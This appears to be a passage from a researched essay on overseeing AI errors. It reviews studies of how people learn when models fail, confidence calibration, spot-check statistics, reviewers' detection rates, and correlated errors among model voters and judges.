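An older experiment comes closer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects of different shapes, sizes and colours on an assembly line were defective. Workers could accept Marvin's judgement, which earned them 4 cents if it was right and lost them 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that found the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid off only when Marvin had more than an 80% chance of being right. The researchers decided at random which kinds of object were defective, so workers had no expertise to draw on and could only learn when Marvin failed.

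In the simplest version, Marvin failed on every object that fitted a rule, such as "small circles", and on nothing else. The researchers then loosened the rule:

| Marvin's failure rate on objects that fit the rule | Failure rate on other objects | Workers' choices over time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | Improved, approaching 100% correct |
| 85% | 0% | Improved, approaching 100% correct |
| 70% | 0% | Improved, but with more distrust of right answers |
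| 85% | 15% | Stayed close to 50% correct |

Workers coped with some randomness in Marvin's errors as long as every error fell within the rule. When errors could occur anywhere, workers learned almost nothing. This is the strongest evidence from human subjects that regular errors can be easier to manage than random ones.

Part of the result may come from the payments. In the last version, a worker who knew the rule perfectly and accepted only the other objects would have earned, on average,

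$$0.85 \times 4 - 0.15 \times 16 = 1 \text{ cent}$$

per acceptance, compared with 4 cents in the first version. So the noise made the rule harder to find and also less valuable to anyone who found it, which gave workers less reason to keep looking. The groups were small, too. Each had 25 workers, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't really playing. That may also have removed some who tried and never worked out the rule.

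Teams scored lower when the rule describing the model's errors had two parts, such as "red squares or small circles", and generally did worse when the objects had more visible features. Learning the rule could be slow, and each wrong acceptance of the model's advice cancelled the earnings from four right ones. One worker first learned to reject the advice on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and eventually concluded that colour didn't matter. The worker was making far fewer mistakes after about 45 rounds.

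Marvin's errors were not only stable but also followed a pattern across different objects, based on features the workers could see. The errors of Model A, the imaginary model that always fails the same 20 questions, might have no such pattern. Bansal and colleagues point out that cases that differ for the machine can look alike to a person, who then can't understand why it succeeds on some and fails on others. Even perfectly stable errors look random to that person.

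People who understand when a model fails can sometimes prevent the failure instead of just rejecting the output. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes simulated battles in which researchers had planted a fault in the AI. In certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom-left quadrant and the player had an odd number of Marines, the AI stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. Players who understood this could keep the AI fighting by positioning their units to draw enemies out of that quadrant. The paper suggests that people may do better with a simpler, more consistent AI than with a more capable but complicated one. The players who worked out the fault may have been better at the game to begin with, so the benefit of understanding it is hard to measure.

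Users' knowledge of a model's errors can also go out of date when the model is updated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that developers should keep updates compatible with what users have come to expect. Bansal and colleagues cite their earlier finding that an update that makes an AI more accurate can still make the human-AI team less successful, if the new version fails where users had learned to trust the old one. Today's chatbots change often enough for this to matter. Jones and colleagues had to replace GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 before their fourth experiment because OpenAI had retired the older model.

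### Learning to discount an overconfident model

A model's confidence can also be wrong in a consistent way. If a model is always overconfident, users might learn to adjust for it. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested this with 200 people over 50 rounds each. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw an AI's judgement of which colour had more dots, along with its confidence. They decided whether the AI was right and immediately found out if it was.

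The two colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so looking harder didn't help. The AI was also right exactly half the time, so always accepting or always rejecting its answer would score no better than chance. Only the confidence figure carried information, and its meaning depended on the group:

| How the AI's confidence behaved | Accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
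| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end. They still accepted 92% of its right answers, so they weren't simply rejecting everything.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that converts the AI's stated confidence, *c*, into the participant's own estimate, *v*, of the chance that the answer is right:

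$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The logarithm of the odds is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below. *b* is the participant's general trust in the AI, and *w* is the weight the participant gives its confidence. After each round, the participant compares the estimate with the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and shifts *b* and *w* by a fraction of the difference. The shift in *w* also depends on how far the stated confidence was from 50%.

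People who saw the overconfident AI began with an average *b* of 0.62, so when it stated 50% confidence, they thought it had about a 65% chance of being right. If it then turned out to be wrong, the difference would be −0.65. This group's average fraction for general trust after a wrong answer was 0.46, so *b* would fall by 0.30, and the next answer at 50% confidence would seem 58% likely to be right. By the end, *b* had fallen to −1.9, so an answer at 50% confidence seemed only 13% likely to be right. But *w* had risen, so they took 90% confidence to mean about a 98% chance. Participants had learned to distrust the AI's middling confidence and rely on its high confidence. The model's predictions matched people's decisions in 75% of rounds.

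Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants counted as non-learners because their accuracy in the last 20 rounds was no higher than 60%. In each of the other groups, fewer than 15% did. The non-learners started out believing that high confidence was a good sign and ended with a *w* of almost exactly zero, which means they stopped trusting the AI's confidence but never came to treat high confidence as a bad sign. The learners reached an average *w* of −2.15. They also changed *w* about 30 times as fast as the non-learners after seeing the AI make a mistake.

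The experiment made learning easier than it would be with a real chatbot. Right and wrong answers had such different confidence levels that an ideal player could have been correct in 97% of rounds, which implies an AUROC above 0.99 in every group except the reversed one. The stated confidence of real models is often nearly useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, as it was in the audit of Apple's on-device model. People can learn to correct for confidence that is always too high, but experience can't help them when confidence is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

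Even the overconfident AI made few errors that most people would call confident. Its confidence was typically about 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. Under the researchers' settings, fewer than 2% of its wrong answers would have shown a confidence of 80% or more.

### How confident errors damage later trust

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, studied errors at much higher confidence. Participants saw 60 invented questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then saw the result. Normally the AI was right 70% of the time and its confidence was a good guide. For one group, the answers to questions 11 to 15 were all wrong and came with a confidence of 70–100%.

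Those five errors had lasting effects. People who saw them bet 5 cents on average and judged the AI correctly 78% of the time, compared with 7 cents and 89% in a group that saw only normal answers. After the errors they earned about 4.0 cents per question, while the comparison group earned 5.2. The AI's confidence had been reliable again since question 16, so the extra caution cost them money, though it would have saved them money if the confident errors had continued.

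Nearly a third of the answers the comparison group saw were also wrong, but these came with a confidence of only 20–55%. The low confidence signalled a likely error, so people learned to bet against these answers and could profit from them. Their bets rose over time. However, the two groups differed in the number of errors as well as in confidence. A third group separates these effects, because it saw no extra errors but did see five right answers with misleadingly low confidence. This group also earned less, at 4.2 cents per question. Misleading confidence therefore does some damage by itself, and slightly more when it leads people to accept something false.

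A single confident error had no significant effect on bets, but three did. Bets fell the most after five errors. Raising the number to seven or nine reduced earnings further, but not bets.

The loss of trust also spread to subjects where the AI had made no confident errors. In another version, the AI made confident errors only in mathematics or only in trivia. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on questions of the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other type. People partly recognised the pattern but overreacted. If a model's errors are confined to one subject, users who react like this will reject good answers on other subjects.

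### Why feedback matters so much

In all these experiments, learning depended on people being told the correct answer within moments. Only Jones and colleagues also tested people without this feedback, and in that condition the adviser's record no longer affected how people behaved on the final question. Because their third experiment assigned feedback at random, the difference is hard to attribute to anything else.

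Users outside a laboratory often don't find out whether a chatbot's answer was right. People tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, which are the things they are least able to check. Jones and colleagues add that financial or dietary advice may take a long time to show results, and that a failed job application can have many causes besides the chatbot's suggestions. Some historical or political questions never get a definite answer.

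The feedback users get can be lopsided. They may never find out whether a recommendation they rejected was right, and if they accept a wrong one, they learn of the mistake only if it causes a visible problem. A doctor who agrees with an AI that a scan is clear might not hear of a missed tumour for months, and by then it would be hard to connect the case with any pattern in the AI's mistakes.

Accurate models also give people fewer errors to learn from. Participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment saw about 25 wrong answers in 50 rounds. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, they would need prompt feedback on about 500 answers to see as many.

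When people get feedback, stable errors that follow a visible rule are probably easier to manage than noisy ones, as the workers who learned to reject small circles showed. Without feedback, a consistently wrong adviser can keep influencing people indefinitely because its behaviour doesn't change, whereas a noisy one might contradict itself when asked again.

People who must judge whether an advanced AI system is safe before release, the case Bowkis and colleagues discuss, are among the overseers who get the least feedback. In more ordinary work, an organisation can provide some of the missing feedback by closely checking a sample of outputs and telling its reviewers what they missed.

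## Which errors does spot-checking find?

A spot-check can miss an error because the sample doesn't include it or because a reviewer reads it and sees nothing wrong. A larger sample helps only with the first problem.

### The chance of catching at least one error

Suppose that a share *p* of outputs is wrong and that a reviewer recognises a wrong one with probability *d*. Each randomly chosen output then has a probability *pd* of being an error that the reviewer catches. Over *n* outputs, the chance of catching at least one is

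$$1 - (1 - pd)^n$$

If 2% of outputs are wrong and a reviewer reads 100 outputs, the chance of finding at least one error depends on *d*, the probability that the reviewer recognizes an error when reading it. The chance is 84% when *d* is 0.9 and 18% when *d* is 0.1. A reviewer with a *d* of 0.1 would have to read about 900 outputs to have an 84% chance.

A clean result is hard to interpret for the same reason. When a reviewer catches nothing in *n* outputs, *pd* is probably below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 100 clean outputs, a reviewer with a *d* of 0.9 can conclude that at most about 3% of outputs are wrong. If *d* is 0.1, as many as 30% could be wrong.

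The formula also treats all errors as equally recognisable. Suppose *d* averages 0.5. If reviewers notice any given error half the time, a second independent reader raises the detection rate to 75%. But if they always notice half the kinds of error and never notice the rest, a second reader finds no further errors, and a larger sample won't reveal the kinds they all miss.

### Many inputs or many runs

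A stable error appears the first time someone tries an input that triggers it, so finding it takes many different inputs. Suppose a model always fails on 0.5% of inputs, and testers can check 1,000 outputs. They have a 99% chance of finding the error if they run 1,000 different inputs once each, but a 39% chance if they run 100 inputs ten times each.

When a model repeats an error, finding one instance can lead to many corrections. If a bookkeeping model always applies a flat tax rate where the law sets brackets, its developers can use one wrong return to find every other return with the same mistake.

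Testers may need to run the same input many times to find a noisy error. A task that fails 5% of the time will pass ten runs in a row 60% of the time, so ten clean runs are weak evidence that a fix worked. Testers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the task fail. Repetition matters most when there are only a few important inputs, such as the procedures that a hospital system carries out every day. If inputs are plentiful and all equally prone to random failure, testers can find noisy errors just as well by trying new inputs, and they might also find stable errors.

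### Reviewing the least confident outputs

Instead of sampling at random, reviewers can start with the outputs about which the model is least confident. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, 40 of them confidently and 10 hesitantly, and that reviewers can check 100 and recognise every error they see:

| Outputs reviewed | Confident errors found | Hesitant errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 least confident | 0 | 10 |
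| 100 at random, on average | 4 | 1 |

Reviewing by confidence finds twice as many errors here, which helps someone who wants to correct as many as possible. But it finds none of the 40 confident errors, and anyone who assumes that the other 900 outputs are correct will estimate the error rate at 1% when it is 5%. A random sample of 100 outputs has about a 99% chance of including at least one confident error. The random sample leaves about 45 errors uncorrected, which matters less in a low-stakes setting, where developers can use the results to retrain the model, than in a high-stakes one.

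The share of errors made with high confidence varies between models and tasks. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) put 532 yes-or-no factual questions to GPT-4.1 mini. The model got 36% wrong, and for 21% of all the questions it gave a wrong answer with a stated confidence of at least 80%. A reviewer who checked only the answers with a stated confidence below 80% would have missed about 58% of the errors.

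Sorting by confidence can work much better. *VERA-8B* (2026) describes a model that looks for audit risks in companies' filings with the US financial regulator. In a test on 310 filings, the system passed 52 to human reviewers and handled the other 258 itself, with about five errors. All 182 of its automatic negative findings were right, so the errors must have been among the 76 positive ones. The evidence still fell short of the developers' standard for certifying the system.

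*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) used both kinds of review on a language model's decisions about clinical trial documents. Experts confirmed 35 of the 40 least confident decisions and all 24 in a random sample of the others. The model seems to have been less confident when it was wrong, but the random sample was too small to confirm this. Finding no errors in 24 decisions is compatible with an error rate of up to about 12%, almost the same as the rate among the 40.

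Reviewers can also rank outputs by an outside estimate of risk, such as whether an answer matches its source. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims, half of which contained planted errors. With time to review 20% of the answers, choosing at random left 80% of the wrong ones unread. Ranking by risk left 60.5% unread, close to the minimum of 60%, because 144 reviews can cover at most 144 of the 360 wrong answers.

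When the ranking also accounted for how serious and how fixable each error seemed, it reached about the same number of wrong answers, but the available evidence could correct about 102 of them instead of 43. In the run that Park and colleagues break down by type of error, the new ranking reached nearly all the altered numbers but none of the answers that stretched a claim beyond its evidence.

Random sampling and confidence can also be combined. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, divide outputs into confidence bands, check a random sample from each, and weight the results by the size of the band:

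$$\text{estimated accuracy} = \sum_j \pi_j \, a_j$$

Here π*ⱼ* is band *j*'s share of all outputs and *aⱼ* is the accuracy of the sample from it. The model's confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, because it only determines how the reviewers divide their effort. In the example above, they might check 50 of the 100 least confident outputs and 50 of the other 900. On average, they would find five errors in the first sample and about two in the second, and the weighted error rate would be 5%, the true figure.

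Choi and colleagues simulated thousands of such audits on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 exam questions, 80.5% of which it got right. With a simple random sample of 200 answers, the estimate would typically be off by about 2.8 percentage points. In the simulations, sampling 200 answers from the confidence bands in proportion to their size reduced this error only slightly, to 2.5 points, while checking the same number in every band raised it to 4.6 points.

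These simulations assume that the checkers are always right. Choi and colleagues also give a correction for imperfect AI judges, which works for human reviewers too. If reviewers accept a share *s* of right outputs and a share 1 − *d* of wrong ones, and accept a share *q* overall, then

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{q - (1-d)}{s - (1-d)}$$

Suppose reviewers accept 98% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones, and accept 90.4% in total. The formula gives a true accuracy of 80%, so 20% of outputs are wrong, about twice the rate the audit seems to show. An organisation has to know *d* to make this correction.

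### People checking a model's answers

Most studies of people who check AI answers suggest that *d* can be low. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with difficult two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The model answered about 75% of them correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

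In the first experiment, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Their final answers were right 71% of the time, less often than the model's original answers. The half who first read the model's arguments for both options scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others.

Each participant answered four questions, one of which the model had originally got wrong. According to the extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 72 of the 192 participants (38%) answered that question correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, so its error was noisy and the participant had little to catch. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking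 for contradictions would probably fail against a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent.

The second experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of points to check. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it, again no better than accepting every answer. Experts later judged that only 39% of the suggested checks on wrong answers were likely to help.

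Doing their own research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI was correct. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs.

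The difficulty of the questions may explain part of the result, since ten people who did the research without AI also averaged 73%. But their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people who had seen the model's answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the pattern would make sense if seeing an answer moves the scores of both good and bad researchers towards the model's accuracy.

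Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful result from 2022, when Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model outperformed either working alone. In the transcripts for factual questions, participants who ended up right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong, and accuracy was highest when participants sent none.

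Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy stops helping once the model knows everything its overseers know. But the message counts are weak evidence for this explanation, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations. On questions about long stories, the number of messages was not clearly related to accuracy.

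### Experts looking for flaws

Someone can reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason, so Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, test whether a reviewer can name the actual error. They assembled long solutions to problems in medicine, science, mathematics, programming, law and Lojban, with expert notes on what is wrong in the flawed ones. The table shows how often human experts and the best of the 2024–2025 models they tested identified the annotated error:

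| Material | Human experts | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical questions chosen to be difficult | 34% | 80% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 60% | 77% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but faulty reasoning | 26% | 40% |
| Legal reasoning, sentence by sentence | 59% | 82% |
| Surgical reasoning, sentence by sentence | 85% | 82% |
| Lojban, sentence by sentence | 87% | 87% |

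If 2% of outputs are wrong and reviewers check a sample of 100, the chance of catching at least one error is 83% when *d* is 0.87 and 41% when *d* is 0.26. Human reviewers' *d* is lowest for arguments that reach the right verdict through faulty reasoning, where checking the conclusion doesn't expose the error.

Some of the human figures may be too pessimistic. The 34% comes from a single clinician, while the surgical figure comes from a majority vote of three. Experts also disagreed about what counted as the error, especially in the programming arguments, so some of the recorded misses may be differences of opinion.

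### Errors in medical drafts and code

Studies of professional work give very different results. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. The medical information service epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the doctors did not adequately address them, which implies a detection rate *d* of 25–35%. The doctors sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

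In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, doctors did better at catching a plainly false statement. One of the study's 50 AI drafts recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and five of the six doctors removed the claim. Six other drafts left something out. When the same doctors wrote notes on those six cases by hand, they omitted the same item 58% of the time. The study suggests that the omissions may have been unimportant, but a doctor who would leave something out is unlikely to notice that it is missing from a draft.

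*For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, likewise warns that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing. But it also cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

There seems to be no good published figure for how often human reviewers miss bugs in AI-written code. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a collection of confirmed bugs from open-source projects, including some that human reviewers caught and some that were found only after developers had accepted the code. Yang, He and colleagues chose how many of each to include, so the collection can't show what share reviewers miss, and the code was not specifically AI-written. They also cite an experiment in which AI-generated reviews helped expert developers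 find more minor problems but did not increase the number of serious problems they found.

A reviewer may also lack the information needed to see a bug. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports that Claude caught all five textbook bugs planted in short programs. Other bugs broke an industry convention that the code didn't reveal, such as how insurers count the days in a year. AI reviewers caught between 0% and 100% of these, depending on the convention and the model. The experiments were tiny, but a human reviewer who doesn't know the convention would face the same difficulty.

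### When errors are rare

Even a skilled reviewer's *d* can fall as errors become less common. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. The students missed 51% of the cancerous cells when 10% of the cells were cancerous, and a smaller share when half were. Some of this difference is reasonable, since a doubtful cell is more likely to be healthy when cancer is rare. But majority votes among seven students missed even more, because voting reinforces a mistake that most of the voters make.

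If people keep reviewing AI outputs in the same way, a more accurate model's remaining errors will be harder to catch. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, and a reviewer's chance of recognizing an error in an output they check falls from 80% to 40%. The chance of catching an error in any one check then falls from 8% to 0.8%, so reviewers would need a sample about ten times as large to have the same chance of catching at least one.

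Epping and colleagues tested a remedy on a platform where people label medical images for rewards. Participants received feedback on the images that had known answers. Raising the share of these images that showed cancerous cells from 20% to 50% led participants to miss fewer cancerous cells in the other images, where the share stayed at 20%.

An organisation could similarly add AI outputs that contain known errors to its reviewers' work. This would keep errors from seeming rare and let the organisation estimate *d*. If reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, *d* would be about 0.6. But the organisation can plant only errors that somebody there recognises, so the estimate will leave out any misconception that everyone there shares.

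## Can other models correct a stable error?

Asking the same model again doesn't correct a stable error, but asking a different model might. Developers use other models as checkers, which accept or reject an answer, and as voters, whose majority answer is used. Neither method helps when the models make the same mistake. In a vote on the car wash question, for instance, the wrong answer, walking, would have won by at least six to one.

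### What a vote needs

The case for voting rests on the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters choose between two answers, each voter is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent. The majority's accuracy then rises toward 100% as more voters join. Taking the majority of repeated attempts removed most of Model B's errors for the same reason.

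A majority vote with other models can correct a model's errors, even if every model's errors are perfectly stable, as long as the models fail on different questions. For example, if Model A always fails the same 20 of 100 two-choice questions, and two other models each fail 20 independently, the vote corrects about 13 of Model A's errors and introduces about three new ones, which leaves about 10. If all three models fail the same 20 questions, the vote corrects nothing.

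Real models fall somewhere in between. Suppose *k* models each estimate a number, their errors each have variance σ², and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors is *k*σ² plus *k*(*k* − 1)ρσ². Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding models shrinks only the second term. Since *k* independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/*k*, the group is worth this many independent opinions:

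$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Three models with a correlation (ρ) of 0.77 are equivalent to 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 1.3.

The figure of 0.77 comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a study that tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between each pair of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. It was 0.78 without the 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

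This correlation is weaker evidence of shared misconceptions than it looks. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, because each outcome would make both wrong by the same amount in the same direction. Some of the 0.77 must likewise come from events that nobody could foresee. Spiro contrasts it with 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier work, which may have measured errors differently. Whatever explains the correlation, averaging these three models gains little and does not remove a bias they share. All three overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, so their average was still about 11 points too high.

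### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests avoid part of this problem, because two models can be wrong in different ways. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, took the questions that both members of a pair got wrong and counted how often they had picked the same wrong option. They used two public leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
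|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more, by 2 points on HELM and 7 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on HELM. By the paper's regression, two models from different companies would agree on about 60% of their joint errors if both had average accuracy, and about 74% if both were one standard deviation more accurate.

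Nobody has established why accurate models agree more. They may learn from increasingly similar data and training methods. They may also have eliminated their careless errors, so that most of their remaining errors are on questions with a tempting wrong option.

Faulty answer keys could produce the same pattern. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions, and two models both give the true answer to these. Suppose they also both fail another 20% of questions and pick the same wrong option on a third of those. They would then seem to agree on 39% of their joint errors. If better models both failed only another 5% of questions, the figure would rise to 52%, even though their real mistakes were no more alike.

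Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that counts all the answers and corrects for accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here *c*_obs is the chance that two models pick the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option and averaged over the questions. *c*_exp is the agreement expected from independent models that are equally accurate and spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Two independent models with 80% accuracy on four-option questions would agree about 65.3% of the time. If they agree 80% of the time instead, κ is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and 1 means complete agreement.

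Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. Models in the more accurate bands were more similar to each other. If this trend continues, the models best able to check a leading system will also be the most likely to share its mistakes.

### Judges favour models like themselves

Checking an answer is a different task from producing one, so a checker might catch an error that it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues tested this by having nine open models judge 39 models' free-text answers to difficult questions as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). The largest of the three Qwen2.5 judges marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct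 and 67% of a large Llama model's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen got 41% right and the Llama 51%.

These are correlations, and the researchers could not make a judge less similar without also changing its abilities. But studies with other designs support the same conclusion. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written them. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models.

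Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to social science, to measure how much a checker helps. The solver keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. The checker's "gain" is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the solver's accuracy without a checker. For example, if a solver is right 60% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of right answers and half of wrong ones, 73% of accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 points. If the checker accepts only a fifth of wrong answers, the gain is 27 points.

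Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another model family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers the more their own solutions resembled the solver's. Stronger models were more inclined to accept their own wrong answers, so being better at solving problems did not help a model check itself.

The gain depends on the solver eventually producing a right answer for the checker to accept, and with a fully stable error the solver never does. A good checker can still reject the wrong answer and warn the overseer, but the right answer has to come from somewhere else.

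### Panels of judges

A panel of models could correct a stable error, but less reliably if its members tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether nine models from seven developers could tell if one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of the 1,000 items, the majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9% of these, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

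*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well small models, with up to 14 billion weights, judged whether solutions were correct. The study tried all ten possible three-judge panels drawn from the five best judges. The best panel beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points, or about 39 of 64,824 verdicts, which is within the margin of error. The judges saw the reference answer, so the result is weak evidence about whether a panel can make up for missing knowledge.

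Larger and more recent models took part in Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. The table compares the three panels with their members:

| Panel | Majority vote | Best member | Average member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine judges of sentence pairs (Kohli) | 72.0% | 71.8% | 67.5% |
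| Best three small judges (Laddha and colleagues) | 89.61% | 89.55% | 89.27% |
| Fifteen models on Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 84.3% | 90.5% | 74.6% |

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting "does not help", which is true for someone who already knows which of the fifteen models is best. Finding that out requires an answer key, and someone who picked a model at random would do about 10 points worse than the vote. The other models correct some of a typical model's errors, though far fewer than independent models would.

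The Colombian study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the group "knows" the answers even when the vote fails. But if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. The study found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, which is better evidence of overlap. But this figure may not be comparable with the 60% on HELM, because the paper doesn't explain how the average treats questions that only one model missed.

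### Shared misconceptions or hard questions?

Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-examined data from the leaderboard study, which Garg also worked on. The researchers assigned each model an ability and each question a difficulty, predicted every answer from the two, and checked whether the remaining errors were still correlated. On HELM, most of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

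The researchers don't conclude that the models are independent, because they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same misconception, the method attributes their shared error to the difficulty of the question. When the researchers analysed only OpenAI's models, which presumably share much of their training, the correlation almost vanished. It reappeared when they added other companies' models. In the more varied Hugging Face data, models still clustered by developer and model family in ways that difficulty could not explain.

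Other attempts to separate the two explanations found a smaller role for difficulty. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and difficulty measured this way explained 7% of the panel's shortfall, or about 14% with finer categories. But this method may underestimate difficulty, because a question can be easy for people and hard for models, as the car wash example shows.

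Some shared failures come from flaws in the test. Of the ten hardest questions in the Colombian study, two were about a document the models hadn't received, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". The researchers attribute failures on others to ambiguity or to a ruling too recent for the training data.

The cause of a shared error makes little difference to an overseer deciding whether to trust a unanimous panel, since the panel is wrong either way, but it does affect the choice of remedy. More capable models should help when the questions are hard, while a shared misconception calls for a checker with a different source of information.

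### Different models, tools and specialists

Choosing models from different companies, the simplest way to seek variety, may achieve little. In Kohli's panel, Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair, at 0.60, and keeping only the best judge from each developer reduced the panel's worth from 2.2 to 1.9 independent votes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) recommends choosing members by how their errors overlap as well as by accuracy. Lowering the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.20 would make nine judges worth 3.5 independent votes, but measuring the overlap requires questions with known answers.

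A different model also has to be good enough to find the errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests models on checking difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 could not reliably find errors in the work of stronger models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, then compared reviewers. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 43% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 57%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models. The experiment may also understate how much a second model helps with mistakes Claude is inclined to make, because the planted errors were not of that kind.

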